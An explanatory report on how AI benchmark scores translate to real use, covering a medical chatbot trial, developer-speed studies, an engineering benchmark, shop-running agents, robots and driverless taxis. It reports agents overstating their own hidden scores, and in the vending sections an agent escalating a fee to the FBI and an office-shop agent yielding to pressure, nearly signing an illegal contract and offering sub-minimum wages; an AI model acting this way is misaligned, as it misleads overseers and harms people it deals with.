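*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published by Bean, Payne and colleagues in Nature Medicine in February 2026, reports an experiment with 1,298 UK adults. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of model behind chatbots. Each participant received one or two of ten written scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Naming any listed condition counted as a success.

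The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and could ask it as many questions as they liked. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
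|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 48% at most | No significant difference from model users |

To match the users' results, the models' own scores would have needed a discount of about 64% for naming a condition and 21% for choosing what to do. The second discount is smaller partly because the models were not very good at that task on their own.

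The control group's 48% is an estimate. Bean and colleagues report that its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if the model users succeeded 34.5% of the time:

Odds with a model = 0.345 ÷ 0.655 ≈ 0.53

Odds in the control group = 0.53 × 1.76 ≈ 0.93

Control group's success rate = 0.93 ÷ 1.93 ≈ 48%

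Having a model therefore lowered performance by roughly 13 percentage points. The control group was also 1.57 times as likely to name a more serious "red flag" condition. Having a model made no detectable difference to the choice of action, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

### Where the right answers went

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost before the model answered and how much afterwards.

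| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. Dividing this by 94.9% gives a ratio of 0.72. Users then named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of their final answers, half as often as the models had mentioned one. Multiplying the two ratios gives the overall figure:

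0.72 × 0.50 = 0.36

The multiplication is valid because both steps use the same models, scenarios and definition of success. If anything, it understates the loss after the model's reply, since some users may have named a condition the model never mentioned.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

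The models made mistakes too. Twice, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Even when the right condition appeared in the conversation, users had trouble picking it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the models' full list. A doctor reading the same replies might have known which suggestion to take seriously, but a layperson had little besides the model's tone to judge by; one participant explained that the AI "seemed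 pretty confident".

Even people with medical training do not reliably perform as well with a model as the model does alone. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with a model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone. In another, AI assistance did not improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays, although the AI alone did better than they did.

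The experiment is still an imperfect guide to deployed performance. Its participants were healthy people paid £2.25 each to act out a medical scenario. They had a written description of the symptoms and could have copied out the whole scenario, whereas a patient has to notice and remember what matters. But a patient also knows what the pain feels like and has a stronger reason to persist with the conversation. It is hard to say which group's advantage is larger.

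### Tests that did not predict the problem

A developer who wanted to avoid these failures would probably test the model on medical exam questions first. Bean and colleagues did this with 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark of licensing-exam questions. They compared each model's exam score with its users' scores in the scenarios, across 30 combinations of model and scenario. The exam score was higher than the users' score for naming a condition in all 30, and higher than their score for choosing a course of action in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% in the scenario.

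A more realistic test has a second model play the patient. These simulated patients read the scenario, questioned the first model and then gave their own answers. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants.

The simulations were also a poor guide to which scenarios would cause trouble. For naming conditions, simulated and human results were unrelated. For courses of action, the relationship was weak, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the ten simulated patients either all got the answer right or all got it wrong. Real people given the same scenario varied much more. A company that replaces its test users with models to save money may therefore learn little about how its customers will fare.

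### Would a newer model help?

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are old. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models, so readers should not assume that the 64% discount applies to the products of late 2026.

Better medical knowledge alone would not have helped these users much. The models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, so only five percentage points were left to gain. Any large improvement would have to come from the conversation, by getting the missing facts from the user and making the best answer hard to overlook.

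Doctors have long treated questioning the patient as part of their job. The patient's account contains most of what is needed for a diagnosis, but someone has to ask for it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases.

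A large Google experiment suggests that chatbots can do some of this asking. Breda and Sunshine (2026), in *SymptomAI*, describe a trial that randomly assigned 13,917 people to discuss their own symptoms with one of five agents, all using Gemini 2.0 Flash. One agent let the user lead the conversation, as an ordinary chatbot does, while the other four asked follow-up questions. Two weeks later, participants reported any diagnosis they had received from a doctor or other provider. All four questioning agents included that diagnosis among their top five suggestions significantly more often than the user-led agent did.

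This is good evidence that the design of the conversation matters, because the model was the same throughout. But Breda and Sunshine scored the agent's list, so their results don't capture any loss that occurs after the model makes its suggestions. Half of the loss in the UK experiment occurred at that stage. Breda and Sunshine's trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether people do better with AI than without it.

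Newer health products may still be sensitive to what users tell them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In more than half of the emergencies, the service recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to an emergency department. In borderline cases, the odds of a change in advice were 11.7 times as high when the description mentioned family or friends playing down the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care. The interval around that estimate is wide, from 3.7 to 36.6, but even the low end would be worrying because relatives often play down symptoms.

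### From patient actors to a Boston clinic

AMIE, a research system from Google, produced much more encouraging results. It interviews patients by text, summarises their answers so that they can correct any mistakes, and then suggests possible diagnoses. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) report in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that AMIE had matched or exceeded primary care doctors in diagnostic accuracy and conversation quality when actors played the patients. The comparison favoured AMIE because the doctors also had to work by text, which they rarely do in practice.

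In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) then tried AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients completed a conversation with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and 98 kept the appointment. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis.

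| Position of the final diagnosis on AMIE's list | Patients | Share of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 56% |
| In the first three | 73 | 75% |
| In the first seven | 88 | 90% |

The 90% result and the UK experiment measure different things, so the first does not refute the second. AMIE's figure counts what was on the system's list, so its nearest equivalent is the 69% of UK conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition. Brodeur and colleagues did not test whether patients came away believing the right diagnosis. AMIE could also list up to seven possibilities, while the models in the UK experiment suggested about two. A patient without a doctor might find it even harder to pick the right one from seven.

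In the clinic, patients supplied the history, and a doctor with the training to interpret AMIE's list chose from it. This division of work is probably the best argument for AMIE's design. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in preparing for 33 of 44 appointments. In another 16 cases, the doctor had not had a chance to read it, partly because the research team emailed the transcripts and they did not always arrive in time.

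The results from the patient actors and the clinic do not provide a sound basis for calculating a discount, because the cases were different and the clinic used a newer model. An improvement in the model could hide a loss from working with real patients. The team also switched models during the clinic study, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because responses had become too slow. It expected little loss of quality.

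Patients rated AMIE's conversation lower than actors had in earlier studies, especially on trust. Fewer than half felt it was honest or would keep their information confidential. Actors have no medical secrets at stake, so a simulation is a poor test of whether real patients will disclose theirs.

### What the clinic study could not show

The 90% figure from the Boston study measures AMIE's accuracy but not its uplift, because the study had a single arm in which every patient used AMIE. Without a similar group of patients who went straight to the doctor, nobody can tell whether AMIE led to better diagnoses, shorter appointments or healthier patients.

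The study compared AMIE's suggestions with the doctors' own. Other doctors, who did not know which were which, rated the lists of diagnoses as similar in quality but preferred the human doctors' treatment plans for practicality and cost. The human doctors had a considerable advantage because they could examine the patient and consult the medical records. They had usually read AMIE's transcript as well, so they were not working independently of AMIE.

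AMIE's list may also have influenced the diagnoses used to score it. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. In many of these cases, the final diagnosis was the judgement of the doctor at the appointment, who may have read AMIE's suggestions beforehand. If those suggestions swayed the doctor, they inflated AMIE's measured accuracy. The problem should be smaller for the 46 patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by a test. AMIE's accuracy was still high for this group, though somewhat lower than for the other 52.

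The safety evidence is limited because a doctor watched every conversation by screen-sharing, ready to stop it, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. No conversation met the criteria for stopping. Brodeur and colleagues count three occasions when the supervisor commented on or corrected something, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six. Patients knew that someone was watching, which may have made them more careful.

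A hundred conversations are also too few to rule out rare dangers. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be

(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If a million users each had one conversation, a 3% rate would mean about 30,000 dangerous conversations.

The clinic also screened out many of the people for whom a chatbot would be riskiest. It excluded patients who needed emergency care, were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or had no device other than a phone. More than half of the clinic's urgent appointments were for people over 60, but only 39% of the participants were known to be 50 or older. None of the participants turned out to need emergency care, so the study offers no evidence that AMIE would recognise a patient who did.

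A randomised trial could answer several of these questions. In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced a nationwide US trial with the telehealth company Included Health, subject to approval by an ethics board. It will compare AI with standard care for real patients. No results appear to have been published by early December. Meanwhile, Google's *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) introduced a version of AMIE for video consultations, again tested in simulated settings.

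Even a successful clinical trial would not show how people fare at home with no doctor involved. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, argue that neither written cases nor patients recruited at clinics are enough to answer this. Researchers would have to enrol people before they fall ill, then record their symptoms and the care they use. Such a study would be slow and expensive, but it would include people who consult a chatbot and then decide not to see a doctor.

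### Novices in a laboratory and experts at a keyboard

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of uplift with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

Experts have the knowledge that novices lack, but they also have less to gain from help. METR, which ran the study of maintainers' verdicts on AI-written code, has tested this with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed the tasks they intended to do, and METR decided at random, task by task, whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports these changes in the time taken:

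| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% longer |

A capable model can make an expert slower because using it takes time. Suppose a programmer needs t minutes to do a task alone. Asking the model and waiting takes q minutes, checking its work takes c minutes, and the work is usable with probability p. If it is unusable, the programmer does the whole task by hand. The average time with AI is then

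q + c + (1 − p)t

Using the model saves time on average only if asking and checking (q + c) take less time than the success rate multiplied by the time the programmer would need alone (pt). With a model that succeeds half the time, a programmer who would need an hour gains if asking and checking take under 30 minutes. One who knows the code well and would need only 20 minutes has to finish both in under ten. A model can therefore help a newcomer and slow down an expert even if its success rate is the same for both.

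The calculation is simplified, since people often repair a bad answer instead of discarding it and may do something else while the model works. But it shows why a benchmark score, which gives at best a rough value for p, cannot predict time saved.

### The developers who stayed away

Both estimates from the later trial have intervals that include no effect. METR nevertheless believes that developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before. It thinks its figures understate the gain, mainly because the trial often missed the developers and tasks that AI would help most.

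To measure how much time AI saves, METR needs developers to do some tasks without it. A growing share of them refused to take part on those terms. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Those who refused tended to expect the most from AI, so if they were even partly right, the trial missed some of the largest time savings.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some of their work because they did not want to risk having to do it without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

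A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. On six of them AI saves 10% of the time, and on the other four it saves 60%. The average saving is 30%. If the developer keeps back three of the four tasks on which AI helps most, the average for the remaining seven is

(6 × 10% + 1 × 60%) ÷ 7 ≈ 17%

Random assignment does not correct for the developer's choice of which tasks to submit, because it happens after that choice. The trial would give a fair estimate for the seven submitted tasks, but a poor one for the developer's work as a whole.

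Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the longest, the remaining ones would make working without AI look quicker than it is, which would again hide some of AI's benefit. Developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, could not easily say how long any one task had taken.

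Some developers told METR that they now took on different work because AI was good at it. If AI saves 18 hours on a task nobody would otherwise have bothered to do, it has not saved 18 hours of useful labour. The trial may therefore understate the time saved on the tasks developers now do with AI, but even an accurate figure could overstate what that time is worth to an employer.

### What people say about their own speed

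Workers report much larger gains. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The returning developers' 18% reduction in time makes them only about 1.2 times as fast.

The survey also asked how much more valuable people's work had become. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. This is lower than the answer for speed, as METR had expected, because people use AI for things that are quick to make but not very important. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far too long, though the project hardly needs it.

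People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In the early 2025 trial, developers overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. It is the only study METR knows of that compared the same people's estimated and measured benefits on the same scale. METR's own employees, who presumably knew about this result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may have been better calibrated, or they may have overcorrected in response to the earlier result.

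The sample probably included a disproportionate number of enthusiasts. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

Still, not all of the difference between the survey and the trials can be treated as exaggeration. The survey came later, when the tools were better, and most of its respondents had different jobs from the developers in the trials. It could also reach people who would never agree to work without AI. METR considers the typical answers on value plausible, but suspects that respondents would give lower ones if they thought for longer.

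The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access to AI for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence too, because the estimates varied widely and employers receive much of the benefit. It suggests that future studies actually take AI away from some respondents for a month.

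## How well do results carry over to unfamiliar and uncontrolled conditions?

AI results carry over well to cases that resemble the test, but often poorly to unfamiliar ones. In an engineering benchmark from November 2026, scores on unfamiliar cases were lower than on familiar ones by about three points or less on some tasks and by nearly 70 on others. No users took part, so the drop can't have come from people leaving out facts or misreading replies, as it did in the medical scenarios. Long jobs are also difficult because a system that rarely makes a mistake at any one step may still make one before it finishes.

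### When field cases differ from test cases

Distribution shift means the cases a system handles in use differ from those its developers trained or tested it on. Sometimes only the task mix changes, as in the earlier example of an office with mostly easy tasks. A customer who knows the mix can then calculate the system's overall success rate in use before buying, by weighting the success rate on each kind of case by its share of the work. The customer can't do this when the work includes a kind of case that the test left out, because nobody has measured the system's success rate on it.

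Say a program reads typed invoices correctly 98% of the time, and a tenth of a firm's invoices are handwritten. The program's accuracy on all the firm's invoices could be anywhere from about 88%, if it misreads every handwritten one, to about 98%, if it reads them all correctly. If half the invoices were handwritten, the range would be 49% to 99%, and the test result would be almost useless to the firm.

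### Visible and hidden cases

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, measured what happens when the cases change and everything else stays the same. They set 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, speeding up a database and locating a series of earthquakes. An agent has between 4 and 18 hours for each task. It can usually try out its work on cases supplied with the task, but its official score comes from hidden cases. On 21 of the tasks, the researchers also scored the finished work on the visible cases, using the same formula:

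Score = 100 × (r − b) ÷ (c − b)

Here r is the raw result, b is the result of the starting solution supplied with the task, and c is an estimate of the best attainable result. Scores cannot go below 0 or above 100. A score of 48 means the agent covered about half the distance from the starting solution to the estimated best, not that it solved 48% of the cases.

Of the models scored this way, the three strongest averaged 64 on the visible cases and 48 on the hidden ones, a discount of 25%. Across all 14 models, the average gap was 18 points, but the gap depended heavily on how the visible cases related to the hidden ones.

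| Visible cases | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way as the hidden cases | 10.6 points |
| Supplied with their answers | 20.9 points |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 23.8 points |
| Different by design, leaving out two tasks | 9.0 points |

Of the two tasks left out of the bottom row, one required the agent to find signs of worn bearings in vibration readings from machines it had no data on, and the other required it to fill the gaps that clouds leave in satellite images of unfamiliar regions. Scores on the visible cases were 67 to 70 points higher than on the hidden ones. On the bearing task, every solution got a perfect score on the visible data, so an agent could not use that data to choose between its attempts.

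On five of the nine tasks in the top row, the gap was at most 3.1 points. The row's average is higher mainly because a single fault that the visible checks miss can make a whole program fail. One in seven software attempts passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases. A small sample of checks can therefore miss an important failure even when it is drawn in the same way as the hidden cases.

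Some models fit the visible cases more closely than others. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a gap of 35 points, about twice the median for the other models. In a task to rebuild machine parts from drawings, its best attempt reproduced two example parts exactly but scored 0.14 and 0 out of 1 on two hidden parts of the same kinds. On visible cases alone, the model would have ranked fifth instead of eighth.

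Most other models, however, kept their places. The rankings on visible and hidden cases had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical. A buyer can therefore trust familiar cases much more for choosing between models than for predicting how well the chosen model will perform.

### Forecasts by the agents

An agent that could predict when its work was likely to fail could warn its user, which would make the gap less dangerous. Cole and colleagues tested whether models can do this by giving each one the log of its own run and asking it to forecast both scores. The models predicted a gap of 5.5 points on average, less than a third of the real one, and overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points. On the bearing and satellite tasks, they forecast hidden scores of 75 to 82, but the actual scores were 24 to 33.

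In half the runs, the agent had noted a risk that its work might not generalise, but its forecasts in those runs were no more accurate. More checking didn't help either. On two tasks, the researchers allowed one more hour on finished work and told some of the agents to check every change against the visible cases. Those agents left their work unchanged far more often, but their hidden scores were no higher than those of agents without the instruction. We would expect this if the agents lacked information about cases they did not have.

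The hidden cases behind the 25% discount were still simulations or prepared data, and nobody built the aircraft, so the discount doesn't measure how much performance drops in the field. The researchers also chose these 26 tasks from about 400 and rejected those that leading models already did well, so the gap may be larger than in ordinary engineering.

### A hospital alarm

In an older case, the hospital-records software company Epic supplied American hospitals with a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Mondal and Bhardwaj, citing a 2021 study by Wong and colleagues, report that the model had done well in internal validation but missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients.

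If 7 in every 100 patients had sepsis, the model would have caught two or three of them while raising 18 alerts. Only about one alert in eight would have been correct, and staff who see that many false alarms may stop responding to the correct ones.

Calculating a discount from these figures would require an internal result on the same measure. The figures also don't prove that unfamiliar patients were the cause, since hospitals also differ in how they keep records and define sepsis. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, which makes the development cases more like those in the field. The original model was much simpler than today's chatbots, so its 67% can't be used to estimate how they would perform. It is still a good reason for a hospital to test a product on its own records first.

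### One mistake in a hundred steps

A long job, such as a freelance project in the Remote Labor Index, has many steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. This is compounding error. If a system gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent and it never repairs one, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. For 100 steps at 99% each:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The system finishes 37% of jobs correctly. It would need to get each step right 99.3% of the time to finish half of them, and 99.9% of the time to finish 90%. A small improvement per step can therefore make an unreliable agent useful.

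The assumptions matter as much as the 99%, as these hypothetical cases show.

| Assumption | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% at every step, independent, no repairs | 37% |
| The same, but the agent repairs 80% of its mistakes | 82% |
| Half of jobs at 99.9% per step, half at 98.1% | 53% |
| 99% for the first 50 steps, 97% for the last 50 | 13% |

The simple calculation is too pessimistic because agents can recover from mistakes. An agent that runs its program, sees an error message and corrects the line loses a little time but can still finish the job. If it repairs four in five mistakes, the share of steps with a harmful mistake falls from 1% to 0.2%, which more than doubles its chance of finishing.

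Correlated failures make the calculation unreliable. In the third row, the average step still succeeds about 99% of the time, but the mistakes are concentrated in the harder jobs, so more jobs finish without any. Trying again also helps less, because the hard jobs stay hard. Three attempts raise the chance of at least one success from 37% to 75% when mistakes are independent, but only from 53% to 69% in the third row.

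Mistakes may also become more common later in a job, as in the bottom row. An agent can run out of room for its earlier notes, or base later steps on a false belief. Multiplying success rates from short tests to estimate performance on a long job would miss this, so it is safest to test full-length jobs.

### A shop in simulation and a shop in an office

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, built Vending-Bench to test how models handle one long job. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that in the original version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with a net worth of $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907, compared with $844 for a person who did the same job.

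The leading model could still fail badly. In one run, Claude wrongly believed that its orders had arrived and, after ten days without sales, decided to close the business. The simulation had no such option and kept charging $2 a day, so the model tried to report the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. One false belief led to a series of mistakes, and a per-step success rate doesn't capture this kind of correlated failure.

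In early 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for an experiment called Project Vend. The shop had a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. People restocked the shelves.

The shop lost money, though Anthropic charted only its net value and gave no total for the loss. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall to a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius then priced below cost. Claudius also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold cola for $3 next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account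 that did not exist. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, announced that it would abolish the codes, and was offering them again within days.

Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, told PYMNTS that the result was worse mainly because the shop dealt with human customers, whereas the customers in the simulation were software. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the UK medical experiment, in which simulated patients did far better than real people. But Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave, which most customers would not do, so the shop may have been a harsher test than an ordinary business.

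A discount calculated from the two shops would be meaningless. The published simulation results are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not the Sonnet 3.7 that ran the office shop, and the stock and customers were different. (A profit in the laboratory and a loss in the field would also produce a discount above 100%, so money is easier to compare in dollars.)

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by late in the second phase. The company had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It had also added software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. A separate agent took over custom clothing and other branded goods.

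No test separates how much of the improvement came from the newer models and how much came from the tools and procedures. Anthropic considers new procedures among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before quoting them. This made prices higher and waits longer, but both were more realistic. Better instructions also reduced unwise discounts.

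Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions, but this probably did little good. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager used the same model as Claudius, so it tended to have the same weaknesses.

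The customers, Anthropic's staff, had also begun to tire of asking for bargains, which would have helped the shop under either model. Measuring how much the new model and the new tools each contributed would require running four shops over the same period, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new tools, with similar customers in all of them.

Even the improved shop often needed people to step in. Claudius and its manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such deals. When someone reported thefts, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Probably nobody had included either situation in a simulation beforehand.

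Andon Labs used lessons from real shops to make its simulation harder. According to Epoch AI, Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. These additions should make the benchmark a better guide to deployment, but only for kinds of trouble that someone has already encountered.

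### Two figures for household robots

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, contrasts robots' 89.4% success rate on a simulated benchmark with 12% on "real household tasks". The report's technical chapter describes both as results from simulations, so the relative drop of about 87% is not a discount from laboratory to field.

| | RLBench | BEHAVIOR-1K |
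|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulation | Simulation |
| Tasks | 18 short ones, such as picking up or stacking objects | Long household activities |
| Best system | EquAct | Robot Learning Collective's entry |
| Complete success | 89.4% | 12.4% |

The tasks in BEHAVIOR-1K are real only in the sense that its designers asked people which chores they wanted robots to do. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the 12% as the success rate on "real household tasks like folding clothing or washing dishes", and readers would naturally imagine a robot in somebody's kitchen.

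The length of the tasks could account for much of the difference. If a robot succeeded at each short action 89.4% of the time, independently and without recovering from failures, it would complete 19 in a row about 12% of the time. The systems also differed, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the gap could arise without any loss from moving to a real home. With partial credit, the best entry on BEHAVIOR-1K met about 26% of the goals, so it completed parts of tasks that it didn't finish.

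Evidence about physical robots is more varied. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed demonstrations and deployments as of February 2026. Roboticists interviewed for the review put the reliability of warehouse picking above 99%. Figure, a robot maker, claimed 95% accuracy for a robot that sorted packages for an hour, though it sometimes struggled before recovering. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on a set of harder tasks, such as turning a key in a lock.

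Warehouses suit robots because their owners can arrange the surroundings. Amazon's picking arm, for example, works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Homes are harder because furniture moves and every kitchen is different. Still, Physical Intelligence's models had folded laundry and tidied in homes outside their training data. There was essentially no evidence about new homes for the other four household tasks in the review. Rivière and Denain sensibly advise against assuming that a robot can transfer a skill until somebody demonstrates it.

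### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis now operate at a large scale on public roads, which are much less controlled than a warehouse. By March 2026, Waymo provided 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US markets, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. By September it served 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Stanford HAI estimates that Baidu's Apollo Go provided about 11 million driverless rides in China in 2025.

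California's regulator publishes more detailed figures. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 Waymo rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year before.

The safety record is good, although the available figures count different things.

| Source and distance | Measure | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
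| Independent study, about 50 million miles | Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Waymo, 271 million miles to June 2026 | Crashes with serious injury or worse | about 3 | about 58 |
| Waymo, same distance | Crashes in which an airbag opened | about 78 | about 435 |
| California, July–September 2026, 33.3 million miles | Any contact, per million miles | 6.0 | – |

The first row comes from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), which covers a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. The counts in the next two rows are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones.

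California's regulator counts every contact, however slight, while most drivers would never report a scraped bumper, so California's 6.0 against the human figure of 4.06 does not show that the taxis crash more often than people. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, raises a similar doubt about the independent study, because crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The doubt is reasonable, but only a large difference in counting would cancel a threefold advantage, and Waymo's own figures for serious crashes are harder to attribute to such a difference.

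All these comparisons are with human drivers, not Waymo's laboratory tests, so they don't provide a field-to-laboratory ratio. They do show that a system can do well in uncontrolled traffic if its operator limits the other conditions. Waymo may run its California service only within an operational design domain, the set of places and conditions that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has approved. The department approved a larger domain in November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*.

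The cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). Stanford HAI says driverless services have so far operated mostly in good weather, with people off-site who can take over when necessary. Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. NetCologne similarly sold fast copper lines in buildings where the wires were short.

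Remote staff also help the cars recover. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California between July and September, about four for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. A trial that counted only unassisted journeys as successes would understate how well the service works for passengers, but a company planning to run such cars without remote staff could not expect the same results.

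Each new city Waymo enters reintroduces some distribution shift, since it has its own roads, weather and drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception to the independent study's favourable result. Austin accounts for only about 8% of the miles in Waymo's own data, so a poor record there would hardly affect the company's average. That average is therefore weak evidence about Denver or Tampa, where Waymo began opening its service to the public in September.

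## How large is the discount, and can one figure serve for all systems?

No single discount fits the evidence. When laboratory results and results from closer to ordinary use are reported on the same measure, the second figure ranges from about a third of the first to almost three times the first. The best-known general estimate, a 37% gap between laboratory and deployed agents, comes from an experiment that deployed no agents.

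### The measured pairs

The table collects the main AI comparisons from the preceding sections. "Nearer the field" means that at least one condition was closer to ordinary use, although most of the figures still come from tests. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) cites Epic's own accuracy figures for its sepsis alarm, which make a ratio possible. "None" marks pairs that give no valid ratio.

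| System and test | Laboratory | Nearer the field | Ratio | Discount | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 87.5% | 53% | 0.61 | 39% | Model version, computation |
| Gemini Deep Think, Olympiad | 83% | 61% | 0.73 | 27% | Model version, computation, marker |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 2.88 | −188% | Harness |
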